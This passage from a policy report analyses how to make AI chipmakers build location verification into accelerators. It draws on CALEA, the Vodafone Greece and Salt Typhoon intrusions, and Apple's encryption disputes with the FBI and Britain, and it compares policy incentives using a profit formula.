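Vodafone used switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. An Ericsson software upgrade in 2003 had installed the functions that copy calls for the police, but Vodafone had not bought the separate system that manages and logs wiretaps. The intruders put their own program on the switches. It operated the copying functions directly, sent a duplicate of each call to prepaid phones and hid itself. In January 2005 the program accidentally interfered with text messages, and Ericsson's engineers found it while investigating the fault.

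The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million (about $100 million) in 2006. CALEA's maximum daily fine would take about 27 years to reach that amount. Greek investigators later suspected American intelligence, and in 2015 Greece issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official.

The switch's existing wiretap functions made it much easier to copy calls, although CALEA did not apply in Greece and someone who could install software on the switch might have found another way. Vodafone wasn't using these functions, so the danger came from having them in the switch at all. This supports Reber's argument against kill switches, which would also be in every chip whether or not any government used them. It is weaker evidence against location checks, which can't read customers' data.

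### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal revealed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into American internet providers. The group got into at least eight US communications companies and reached dozens of countries, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). Its reported targets included the communications of Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates for president and vice-president, according to Federal News Network's *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack* (2025).

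The intruders also reached information about court-authorised wiretaps. EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) reports that they accessed wiretap and data requests that federal agencies had made under CALEA. Such requests would be especially valuable to Chinese intelligence because they could show which of its agents the FBI was watching.

The FCC says Salt Typhoon got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and federal investigators have described it taking over large routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Carriers would have had those weaknesses without CALEA, but the law made the break-in more damaging by giving the intruders more to steal.

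The equivalent in a record of chip locations would be the list of failed checks under investigation. A smuggler who saw it could tell which operations the authorities had noticed. Nvidia or BIS, whichever holds the results, should probably keep that list separate from the ordinary data.

### The regulator's response and its reversal

In January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks. It relied on section 105, which allows a wiretap inside a carrier's switching premises to begin only with legal authority and the active involvement of a carrier employee. The FCC reasoned that carriers therefore had to prevent every unauthorised interception, including by foreign hackers. It said they were unlikely to do so without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof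 of identity at login. It also proposed requiring communications companies to write and follow cybersecurity plans.

Three trade associations, CTIA, NCTA and USTelecom, asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. The FCC, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, withdrew it in November 2025 by a vote of two to one. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) called the old requirements "prescriptive and counterproductive".

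The FCC's legal reasons for the reversal have some merit. Section 105 mentions only switching premises, while the January ruling covered a carrier's whole business. The FCC also concluded that it could not enforce CALEA directly without first writing rules, and it had not sought comments before issuing the ruling. Its policy argument is less convincing because it relied on security improvements that carriers had promised to make voluntarily, including faster repair of known flaws, and much of its evidence that these worked came from the carriers' associations. Anna Gomez, who voted against the reversal, said the attack had exposed "just how few incentives exist" to make companies fix their weaknesses.

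Congress may not add many binding security rules for telecoms. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which government and industry would write security practices for the companies within 18 months (Starks 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Following the practices would be voluntary, as would certification by an outside assessor.

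So CALEA is much stricter about providing access than about protecting it. Police notice when a wiretap doesn't work and can go to court, but customers bear much of the harm from a carrier's poor security and may never find out. If Congress requires location checks, it would do better to require protection for the keys and records in the same law than to leave a regulator to infer that duty 30 years later.

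### How accelerators differ

| | CALEA | Location checks on accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | Carriers serving customers in the United States | Chipmakers and exporters selling worldwide |
| When the function is used | After a court order or other lawful authorisation | Repeatedly, on chips nobody suspects |
| What it reveals | Conversations, and who called whom | Roughly where a chip is |
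| Public money | $500 million for older equipment | No comparable fund |

CALEA had little effect on competition between carriers because Americans who disliked it could not switch to an exempt carrier. Foreign buyers of accelerators, however, can at least consider Huawei. Makers of telephone switches were more like chipmakers, since they also sold worldwide. But many governments in their foreign markets wanted wiretaps too, and a buyer's own police would usually use the function. European governments agreed on similar requirements in 1995.

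A location check on a GPU in Malaysia would mainly serve the US government. Nvidia or BIS could share the results with Malaysian officials, who may have their own reasons to stop smuggling. Sharing them would make the arrangement more like CALEA and might make foreign buyers more willing to accept it.

The requirement for a court order would be hard to copy, because investigators would have to suspect a particular chip before checking it, and by then a smuggler might have unplugged it. The requirement for a carrier's employee to act is more useful. Nvidia could run the checks automatically but have a named employee review each failure before anything went to BIS. Metering is more like a wiretap because it records what a customer does, so the case for requiring a court order to view those records is stronger.

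The lack of public money matters less for chipmakers than it did for telephone companies. The highest estimate for a network of landmark servers is $12.5 million a year, and at that rate CALEA's $500 million would fund one for 40 years.

### What Congress could copy

Section 106 may be the most useful part of CALEA for chips. Under the Chip Security Act, the exporter could be a server maker such as Super Micro, which can't add a location check without Nvidia's help. Requiring chip designers to supply the feature promptly and at a reasonable charge would solve that problem. Congress or Commerce should also specify how to calculate the charge, because the manufacturers' opening prices were far from what the FBI eventually paid.

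A safe harbour could also ease chipmakers' worry about liability for what tracking reveals. A standard could specify how often to check, how many missed replies count as a failure and how quickly to investigate, so a company that followed it would know it had done enough. Nvidia would have great influence over the standard and might try to make it match Fleet Intelligence, so outsiders would need a right to challenge it, as CALEA provides. Commerce should set a deadline for settling those challenges, or they could take as long as the punch list did.

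The Chip Security Act gives companies at least as much freedom over design as CALEA does, since they might comply through inspections alone. But the June version of the act is much vaguer about the result, calling for significant confidence that nobody has diverted a chip, whereas CALEA states what a carrier must be able to deliver. Commerce could make this more specific by requiring, for example, that a vendor be able to determine, within a week of a request, which country a chip is in. It could also adapt CALEA's limit on decryption by stating that no vendor has to reveal what its customers are computing.

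CALEA's fines of up to $10,000 a day are far too small to copy for chipmakers, since Nvidia takes in that much in less than a second. The existing penalties for export violations rise with the value of the sale, so they suit an industry this size much better.

The exemption for old equipment would do less harm with accelerators than it did with telephone switches. A switch could stay in service for decades, which is one reason so few landline switches had CALEA software in 2006. Amazon expects an accelerator to work for five or six years. If Congress covered only new chips, most of the computing power abroad would probably come under the rule within a few years, especially while each generation is much faster than the last.

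## Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone for the FBI

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) doesn't require phone makers to help police read data stored on a customer's phone. In February 2016 the FBI asked a court to order Apple to help anyway, under the All Writs Act of 1789, and dropped the case six weeks later. The dispute matters to chipmakers because Apple, like Nvidia, held a signing key that let it change products it had already sold.

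### What the FBI wanted Apple to write

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out later that day. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that Farook's employer, the county health department, had given him for work. The FBI had a warrant and the consent of the county, which owned the phone, but didn't know the passcode.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016) explains why the FBI couldn't simply guess the iPhone's passcode. Decrypting the phone's files required both the passcode and a 256-bit key fused into the phone at manufacture. Copying the files to a faster computer would not have helped, because that computer would have lacked the key. On the phone itself, someone had to type each guess on the screen. Apple's software imposed waits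 of up to an hour after repeated wrong guesses, and could make the data permanently unreadable after ten.

On 16 February Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge, signed the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016). It required Apple to:

1. bypass or disable the auto-erase function;
2. let the FBI submit guesses electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless connection;
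3. remove any delay between guesses that the software added.

The order suggested that Apple write a special software file that would run in the phone's temporary memory and be tied to the phone's identifier so that it would work only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely. It could also propose another method and had five business days to object.

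According to Apple's published security guide, the hardware itself limited passcode guesses to about one every 80 milliseconds. Trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would therefore take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, and trying all six-digit passcodes would take 22 hours. The FBI needed Apple only to remove the protections that made a short passcode safe, not to break the encryption.

The FBI could presumably have hired engineers to write such a file, but the phone would not have run it, because iPhones accept only system software that Apple has signed with its secret key. The U.S. Department of Justice therefore argued that only Apple could help.

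The government could also have tried to get the key itself. Apple (2016) complained that a footnote in the government's March brief implicitly threatened to demand Apple's source code and signing key, and called the security implications "catastrophic". The threat had some precedent. In 2013 a court had ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, to hand over its private encryption keys, and the owner closed the service. Demanding the key would have gone much further than ordering Apple to sign one file, because the FBI could have used the key to prepare its own software for other iPhones.

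### The arguments over the All Writs Act

The All Writs Act lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to their work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In 1977, in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.*, the Supreme Court upheld an order under the act requiring a telephone company to help the FBI install a pen register, a device that records the numbers someone dials. Since then, courts have considered how closely a company is connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it is, and whether its help is necessary.

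In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), prosecutors argued that the burden on Apple was small. By Apple's own estimate, the job might take as few as six of its 100,000 employees and as little as two weeks. Apple replied that courts had previously asked companies only to use tools they already had. In one telephone-tracing case, the programming took less than a minute. Apple would have had to create and test a new version of its operating system, which it called "GovtOS" and considered too dangerous to build. That amount of work is trivial for Apple, so the dispute was mainly about the risks once the software existed.

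Prosecutors stressed that the order covered a single iPhone. But an Apple engineer, Erik Neuenschwander, said that adapting the software to another phone of the same model would probably take minutes. Manhattan's district attorney had 155 to 160 devices he wanted to open, and officials in Sacramento had more than 100, according to Apple's motion, reproduced in *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016). James Comey, the FBI's director, told Congress he would "of course" go back to the courts in future cases. Apple's argument was stronger because, although the signature would have stopped the FBI from reusing the file on a second phone, another court could have ordered Apple to sign a second file.

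Apple also claimed that the order violated its right to free speech. Digital Trends' *Apple files a motion to vacate the FBI's request* quotes Apple's objection to "compelled speech", which treats computer code as a form of expression. The government answered that it wanted functional code in a commercial product, and that any effect on speech was incidental. Of Apple's arguments, the free speech claim would probably help a chipmaker least, since governments routinely require products to perform particular functions.

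Apple's last main argument was that Congress had already decided who must help the police. According to the law firm Weintraub, Apple argued that CALEA and related laws specify which companies have to assist and leave out companies like Apple. The government replied that CALEA didn't forbid the order. In a similar case in New York, it argued that CALEA dealt with messages in transit, not data stored on a phone.

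### The New York ruling

The New York case concerned an iPhone 5s that belonged to Jun Feng, who had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy. The phone ran iOS 7, an older version of Apple's software from which the company could already extract data. Orenstein (2016), the magistrate judge, notes in *Memorandum and Order* that Apple had done this for the government at least 70 times. Apple had also supplied technical wording for the proposed order, and it challenged the government's legal authority only after Orenstein asked for the company's view.

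Orenstein refused the government's request on 29 February. He ruled that a court order isn't "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" if it gives the government a power that Congress has considered and chosen not to grant. He pointed out that the government had applied for the order the same day Comey told Congress the administration was not seeking legislation.

He also found that the other considerations favoured Apple. The telephone company in the 1977 case owned the lines that the suspects were using, whereas Feng owned his phone and Apple had no part in his crimes. The government also had not proved that it needed Apple's help, because it had told another court that it had a tool for getting past iPhone passcodes.

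Orenstein's analysis of the burden on Apple is the most useful part of his ruling for other vendors. He counted the cost of the work, possible damage to Apple's brand, and limits on its freedom to decide "the kind of corporation it aspires to be". He had asked prosecutors whether their argument would let a court force an unwilling drug company to supply drugs for executions. They replied that it would depend on the facts, which suggested to Orenstein that their theory had no clear limit.

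| | New York | San Bernardino |
|---|---|---|
| Phone software | iOS 7 | iOS 9 |
| Could Apple already do it? | Yes | Only by writing new software |
| First decision | Refused, after hearing Apple | Granted, before hearing Apple |
| How investigators got in | Someone supplied the passcode | An outside firm found a method |

So Apple won the case in which helping would have been easy and initially lost the one in which it would have been harder. But Pym granted the San Bernardino order the day the government applied, without a written analysis of the law. Orenstein gave much fuller reasons for his ruling, though neither decision bound other courts.

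### How the FBI got in without Apple

On 21 March, the day before Pym was due to hear both sides, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it reported that the method had worked. *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (Pym, 2016) cancelled the original order on 29 March and dismissed the remaining motions as moot. The government had appealed against the New York ruling on 7 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*, but it withdrew in April after someone supplied Feng's passcode.

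In March 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on whether the FBI had misled Congress and the court about needing Apple's help. He found no evidence that the FBI had been able to open the phone when its officials said it couldn't, but he found that it hadn't thoroughly searched its own organisation or contacted outside companies before going to court. The chief of a specialist hacking unit began asking companies for help only after a meeting on 11 February, five days before the application. One company was already about 90% of the way to a solution. The head of the unit that had been working on the phone was reportedly frustrated when the company's success ended the case against Apple.

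The findings support Orenstein's scepticism about claims that only the vendor can help, though they don't show that the FBI lied. In 2020 the Justice Department publicly pressed Apple to open two more iPhones, which had belonged to a gunman at a naval base in Florida. The FBI again got into them without Apple's help. No appeal court settled whether the All Writs Act can force a vendor to write and sign new software.

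### The incentive to design away the ability

Apple could extract data from phones running iOS 7, so courts ordered it to. In 2014 it introduced iOS 8, which made the passcode part of the encryption, and it told Orenstein that it could no longer unlock such phones. The San Bernardino case showed that Apple still had one way to help, which was to use its signing key to approve software that removed the limits on guessing the passcode. Prosecutors wrote that Apple "retains the technical ability to comply" and so should have to. If Apple had designed the guessing limits so that its own software updates couldn't change them, it would have had no way to help the FBI.

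A government can compel a vendor to unlock a device if the vendor is able to, which gives the vendor a reason to give up that ability. Apple dismissed as "nonsense" the claim that it had improved security to obstruct the police, and said it was protecting customers from hackers. That motive is believable and would lead to the same design, since a thief might also be able to use any way into the phone that Apple had. The legal risk would have strengthened Apple's existing motive.

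If an accelerator vendor such as Nvidia keeps records of where customers' GPUs are, investigators can demand them more easily than the FBI could demand Apple's help, because a subpoena for existing records doesn't require anyone to write software. Nvidia could avoid this by deleting the records quickly or encrypting them so that only the customer could read them, but either choice would make them less useful for catching smugglers, especially if the customers themselves are smuggling.

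A court could order Nvidia to use its firmware signing key to sign special firmware that made one suspect's GPUs report their location or run slowly, although somebody would still have to install it. Nvidia can't destroy the key because it needs it to sign bug fixes, which is also why Apple kept its own. But Nvidia could design future chips to accept an update only if the owner had signed it too. It could also publish a log of every firmware version and make chips reject any version missing from the log, so that customers would notice a special one.

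Both designs would reassure a foreign bank worried about secret American orders. The log would be compatible with a location check that every customer knew about, but requiring the owner's signature would let a smuggler refuse the check. Governments that rely on occasional court orders could therefore push vendors towards designs that make later governance harder. A law that required a specific, limited ability would reduce this danger, because vendors could not legally remove it.

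### How refusal helped Apple's business

The U.S. Department of Justice accused Apple of a "deliberate marketing decision" to make phones that the government couldn't search. Apple replied that it had produced 627 advertisements in the United States since introducing the new encryption, and that none had promoted its ability to block law enforcement. That reply covers only advertisements. Apple had also marketed the encryption on its website, where it told customers in 2014 that, unlike its competitors, it could not bypass their passcodes and so couldn't carry out warrants for data on phones running iOS 8.

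Orenstein thought Apple's position reflected both its commercial interest and the policy preferences of its leaders. Apple sold phones to people who wanted their data kept private, and a public fight with the FBI was convincing evidence that it would protect that data. Apple also risked little, because the government was not threatening to stop it from selling phones. How many extra phones it sold as a result is unknown.

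Nvidia made a similar appeal to customers' trust in its 2025 post against kill switches, but refusal is much less attractive for Nvidia than it was for Apple. Foreign buyers might reward Nvidia for refusing to build in American controls, but it needs an export licence for each sale to them, which the US government can deny.

### Britain's secret order

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data that customers had protected with Advanced Data Protection. This optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service, encrypts backups, photos and notes so that even Apple can't read them. The Washington Post revealed the order in February and reported that it applied to users worldwide. The government issued the order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which it can require a company to maintain the ability to provide data and can forbid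 the company to disclose the order.

Apple did not build the access. On 21 February it stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain, and said that existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups, so British police can obtain the backups with a warrant. The withdrawal gave the government much of the access it wanted to British customers' data, but no new access to the data of customers elsewhere. Apple also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April 2025 the tribunal refused to keep even the basic details of the case secret.

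The US government then intervened, because the order could have exposed Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, limited to British users. Apple had still not restored the feature in Britain. The tribunal had been due to hear the original challenge in early 2026. The secrecy rules make it hard for outsiders to know whether an order remained in force later that year.

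British law let the government demand that Apple restore its ability to comply, so removing that ability did not protect Apple as it might have under the All Writs Act. Apple's remaining choice was to withdraw Advanced Data Protection from Britain. This did fairly little harm to its business, because the feature was optional and free, and Apple could keep selling iPhones there without it.

If a smaller country demanded a way around an optional security feature, such as confidential computing, Nvidia would be more likely to drop the feature than to withdraw the accelerator from that country and lose the sale. It couldn't drop a location check that the US government required, because chips without one would no longer be legal to export.

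### Where the comparison fails

Apple could present its refusal as a defence of ordinary people because a phone holds its owner's messages, photographs and a record of their movements. Nvidia would find it harder to win public sympathy for refusing to build a location check into its accelerators, because they are industrial equipment.

In another respect, a location check would go much further than the FBI's request, because it would apply to every exported accelerator for as long as it was in use. The FBI wanted to search one phone that it already had, with a warrant and the owner's consent. A judge could hardly create a system of location checks under the All Writs Act, which exists to help courts with the cases before them.

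Apple's best legal argument, which Orenstein also relied on, was that Congress had declined to give the government the power it wanted. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, a chipmaker won't be able to make that argument about checks for diversion. It could still use Orenstein's reasoning to resist an official who wanted it to sign special firmware that the act didn't mention.

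## Policies that would change a chipmaker's calculation

As long as no law requires a governance feature, a chipmaker can treat it like any other product decision and compare the sales it would gain and lose, the penalties it might avoid and the cost of the work. Most policies meant to encourage these features change one of those amounts. Writing the comparison as a formula helps show which policies could change the decision and which are too weak.

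### The decision as a formula

A chipmaker that cared only about profit would build the feature if

m(G − L) + qF > C

The left side adds the change in profit from sales to the expected saving on penalties. If a feature cut the chance of a $1 billion fine from 30% to 10%, q would be 20% and the expected saving would be $200 million. The table defines each symbol and gives its value in an example that uses Nvidia's figures.

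| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| m | Profit on each dollar of sales | 0.7 |
| G | Sales gained per year | 0 |
| L | Sales lost per year | $9.6 billion |
| q | Fall in the chance of a penalty | To be worked out |
| F | Size of the penalty | $9.2 billion |
| C | Cost of the feature | $0.5 billion |

The margin is slightly below Nvidia's actual one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October, and Mint reports that the company expects 71–72% in the next. The lost sales are four times the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed chips in China in the quarter to October, which assumes that the feature would end all of those sales. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of purchases to Megaspeed. The penalty is twice that amount, the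 legal maximum, and assumes that every purchase involved a violation by Nvidia. The cost is a guess, and a high one for a location check.

Nvidia would lose 0.7 × $9.6 billion = $6.72 billion of profit and spend $0.5 billion on the feature, a total of $7.22 billion. Building therefore pays only if

q > 7.22 ÷ 9.2 ≈ 78%.

A feature could achieve that only if Nvidia's chance of paying the maximum penalty was at least 78% to begin with. But Nvidia has since stopped selling these chips in China and leaves those sales out of its forecasts. With no sales there to lose, L is zero, and building the feature pays if q exceeds 0.5 ÷ 9.2, or about 5%.

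L may still include sales elsewhere, because Transformer describes Nvidia's worry as a loss of trust among overseas customers in general. Data-centre customers other than hyperscalers spent $47.5 billion with Nvidia in the October quarter, an annual rate of $190 billion. If Nvidia lost 1% of that business because of the feature, the threshold would rise from 5% to 20%.

### What the formula leaves out

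The illustration compares a yearly loss with a single penalty. If the feature caused Nvidia to lose its China sales for three years, the lost profit would be about $20 billion, more than Nvidia would save even if it were certain to avoid the maximum penalty. That penalty is also very high by past standards. Cadence paid $140 million in 2025, and avoiding a penalty of that size would not offset the assumed cost of the feature even if q were 100%. A feature built now also cannot undo past sales to Megaspeed, so the $9.2 billion represents a future case of the same size.

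Shortages make both G and L matter less. While customers are queuing for chips, Nvidia can sell to somebody else if a suspicious buyer rejects its chips, and it gains little from permission to sell in another country.

The value of q could even be negative. A location check can give a vendor the knowledge that makes it liable, which could raise its chance of a penalty by more than catching smugglers early lowers it.

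The formula leaves out politics. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds during a week of congressional hearings, when lawmakers' goodwill was probably worth more to it than anything in the formula.

### How much each policy could change

The next table applies one policy at a time to the illustration. The size of each policy is an assumption, chosen to be large but not absurd. The last two columns give the value q would have to exceed.

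| Policy | Term it changes | With $9.6 billion of sales at risk | With no sales at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | None | 78% | 5% |
| Mandate on which $50 billion of exports depends | G, and part of L | Pays even if q is zero | Pays even if q is zero |
| Easier licences that add $5 billion of sales | G | 40% | Pays even if q is zero |
| Maximum penalty of three times the sale | F | 52% | 4% |
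| Safe harbour | q | 78%, but easier to reach | 5%, but easier to reach |
| Government pays the whole cost | C | 73% | 0% |
| A buyer worth $24 billion a year insists on the feature | G | Pays even if q is zero | Pays even if q is zero |
| Open design and audit that halve the lost sales | L | 42% | 5% |

For a mandate or a demanding buyer, G counts the sales that the vendor would lose by not building the feature.

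### A mandate on every vendor

A mandate is powerful because it makes refusing to build a feature far more expensive than building it. It also stops American vendors from taking each other's customers by leaving the feature out. The Chip Security Act is the obvious example. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* quotes Warren describing the act's aim as ensuring that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The June text is looser, since a vendor might comply through audits without adding anything to its chips.

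That U.S. House text also contains some encouragement for vendors. Commerce would have to develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt the mechanisms. It would also have to explain how the rule could work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad, and compare foreign chips with American ones every year, which might reveal whether the rule was driving customers away.

A US mandate doesn't bind Huawei. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the act with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites with no American parts, which the rules didn't cover. Congress did not let the president reverse the policy until the defence act of January 2013.

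The satellite case is a fair warning about what buyers may do over ten or fifteen years. But satellite buyers had capable suppliers in Europe, while accelerator buyers outside China have few alternatives to American designs. A location check is also much less burdensome than a munitions licence. The article's evidence about chips is weaker. It cites Huawei's rising shipments inside China, but American export bans and Beijing's policies can explain that rise, and no tracking mandate was in force at the time.

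A tougher mandate would increase the risk of losing buyers. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new chips must prove their location securely "in order to function", which would add the power to stop a chip from working. It also suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases and having them rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would make chips easier to track, but customers other than hyperscalers provide 44% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and their spending nearly tripled in a year. Nvidia would probably fight that proposal much harder than it fought location checks.

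### Easier export licences

A government could let vendors sell more if they include the feature, instead of punishing those that leave it out. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress sets out the most detailed version in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

Burga's proposal builds on an exemption in the AI Diffusion rule that let a company in a partly restricted country receive the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The exemption had no limit for the country as a whole, so a smuggler could get more chips by setting up more shell companies. He would cut the allowance to 200 in places where he suspects diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate.

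To earn the certificate, a vendor would have to show that it and BIS could check regularly, such as every month, that the chip had not gone to a forbidden country. Starting ten months after the rule appeared, the vendor could instead offer a feature that sharply reduced the chip's usefulness for forbidden work. Either feature would have to resist tampering, and the vendor would have to prove that it worked. BIS would approve each chip model once, not each shipment.

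At Burga's price of $25,000 a chip, the certificate would be worth up to $37.5 million a year in sales to each affected customer. If the feature lost Nvidia no sales elsewhere, about 20 customers buying the full amount would cover its assumed $0.5 billion cost. If $9.6 billion in sales were at risk, Nvidia would need about 275 such customers.

Burga points out that his plan could not weaken export controls, because it only tightens them for ordinary chips. That is good for security, but it makes the plan a poor reward for the chipmaker, which would be working to regain sales it already had. The chipmaker might prefer to lobby against the tighter controls.

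There is some precedent for relaxing controls on safer products. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export rules if the owner encrypted it well enough, and the big American cloud companies now advertise services that meet the standard. But their customers wanted encryption anyway, and few chip buyers want a location check. The Diffusion rule is a closer precedent. It required certain foreign data-centre operators to be able to show that their chips had not left the country, and it named delay measurement as one way to do so. The Trump administration scrapped the rule before anyone could learn whether the requirement encouraged vendors to build the feature.

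Since November 2026, exporters have needed licences to ship chips to several South-East Asian countries. Commerce could promise quicker decisions for chips with a working location check. The June version of the Chip Security Act asks Commerce to recommend that kind of flexibility.

A promised reward would influence vendors only if they believed they would receive it. In less than a year, Washington restricted the H20, licensed it for a share of the revenue, then licensed the stronger H200 under different terms. The reward for building a location check could disappear before the check is finished. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes the H20 deal as a sign that the government is willing to use commercial bargains to govern chips. The deal also shows how such bargains fail, because Beijing discouraged the purchases and Nvidia earned very little from the license.

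### Penalties and rewards for informants

If Congress tripled the maximum penalty but BIS kept settling for small sums, little would change, because companies respond to the penalty they expect. A larger penalty would also give vendors a reason not to build location checks if those checks made them more likely to be found liable.

Better detection of violations might do more. The U.S. Senate passed the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects because of their information. The sponsors of the House version argue that BIS often lacks timely and credible information about violations, according to the Office of Rep. Kean.

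The process would work as follows:

1. An informant, who need not be American, reports a violation through a secure website or anonymously, perhaps through a lawyer.
2. Within 60 days, Commerce decides whether the report is credible and, if so, opens an investigation.
3. If the case leads to a fine, Commerce may pay an award based on how accurate and useful the information was. It can require informants to identify themselves before it pays them.
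4. The money comes from a fund that receives the fines from such cases.

An employer that sacked someone for reporting could have to reinstate them and pay twice their lost wages.

Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* relays a claim by the lead sponsor's office that at least eight smuggling networks have made deals worth more than $100 million each. On a $100 million sale, the maximum civil penalty of $200 million would bring an informant $20–60 million, which might well persuade a warehouse worker in Malaysia to risk reporting it.

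But the award depends on what the government collects, and a shell company that has disappeared pays nothing. Informants will earn most by reporting companies with money, such as server makers and Nvidia, so the bill is more useful for influencing chipmakers than its title suggests.

Suppose informants raised a careless vendor's chance of a penalty from 10% to 30%, but raised the chance for a vendor with a good location check only from 5% to 10%. Then q, the amount by which the check reduces the chance of a penalty, would rise from 5 to 20 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and informants could instead lower q if the check produced records that engineers could report. A vendor could avoid that risk by acting on the records.

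People who learn of a violation through certain compliance or audit jobs generally aren't eligible for an award until 120 days after they tell the company's senior compliance officer, among others. This encourages companies to act quickly, because they would have about four months to deal with an internal warning before the person who raised it had a financial reason to go to the government.

### Safe harbours

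A safe harbour modelled on CALEA's would protect a vendor from penalties for diversion it failed to catch, provided it had followed a set procedure. If this protection cut the chance of the $9.2 billion penalty from 10% to 2%, it would reduce the vendor's expected penalty by $736 million, more than the assumed cost of the feature.

The June version of the Chip Security Act has no safe harbour, and any breach of the act would count as a breach of export law. A vendor could therefore face penalties for both a faulty check and the diversion it missed.

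A workable safe harbour might set a schedule for checks and investigations and require the vendor to report cases it could not explain. It should not cover a vendor that kept selling to a customer after finding strong evidence of diversion. Congress would probably have to write the safe harbour into law, because a promise from BIS would not stop the Justice Department from bringing criminal charges.

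A vendor could gain immunity by doing only a weak check. If the standard accepted a yearly visit to count servers, the vendor could pass even if smugglers had filled the racks with dummy servers. Legal protection would then remove one of the vendor's few reasons to check more carefully.

### Public money and government contracts

A subsidy to cover the cost of the feature would barely change Nvidia's decision when billions of dollars of sales are at risk. Nvidia made $65.3 billion of net profit in the October quarter, a rate at which it earns the assumed $0.5 billion cost in about 17 hours. The same cost would be 6% of AMD's latest quarterly data-centre revenue, so a subsidy might matter more to AMD.

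It might also matter for features that nobody has proved at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the act's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. If chipmakers believe that, they must expect a cost well above any estimate for a simple location check. A public trial with results open to every vendor would show whether they were right. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests a larger government project to develop ways of verifying international agreements, including features built into chips.

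Under CALEA, the FBI bought wiretap software from manufacturers, but many telephone companies never switched it on. A government that pays for a chip feature should therefore withhold some of the money until customers are using the feature.

The government could refuse to buy accelerators that lack the feature. Petrie and colleagues recommend requiring tamper protection and attestation in chips for high-security government work, and adding both to the FedRAMP standard for cloud services. They warn that suitable standards for tamper protection in AI chips often don't exist yet, so someone would have to write them first. A FedRAMP requirement could affect more chips than direct purchases would, because hyperscalers want government business. But hyperscalers could comply by reserving a separate group of machines for government work and leaving the rest of their chips unchanged.

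Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president can use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". The government could try to use it to make Nvidia prioritize a contract for tamper-resistant accelerators. Forcing Nvidia to put the same feature in other customers' chips would be a much more aggressive use of the law, and the company would have good reason to sue. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a government takeover of advanced AI development, says the feasibility of using the act so broadly is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

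### Demands from large buyers

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter, 56% of its data-centre sales. At that rate, a customer making a tenth of those purchases spends $24 billion a year. Losing that customer would reduce Nvidia's annual profit by almost $17 billion, far more than any government payment under discussion.

Large buyers already want attestation, which protects them and their customers. They have much less use for a location check because they know where their chips are, so a hyperscaler is unlikely to require one from its supplier unless a regulator or an important customer demands it. Even then, the hyperscaler could not credibly threaten to switch suppliers while all of them are short of chips. For now, Nvidia is pressuring buyers instead, using preferred access to its chips to make foreign cloud companies accept tracking.

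Lenders may be a better source of demand for location verification. Some neoclouds borrow against their GPUs, and a bank would want to know that those GPUs haven't been smuggled to China. If banks charged less for loans against chips with verified locations, neoclouds would have a commercial reason to ask chipmakers for the feature. But banks might be satisfied with physical inspections and insurance.

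### Open designs and independent audits

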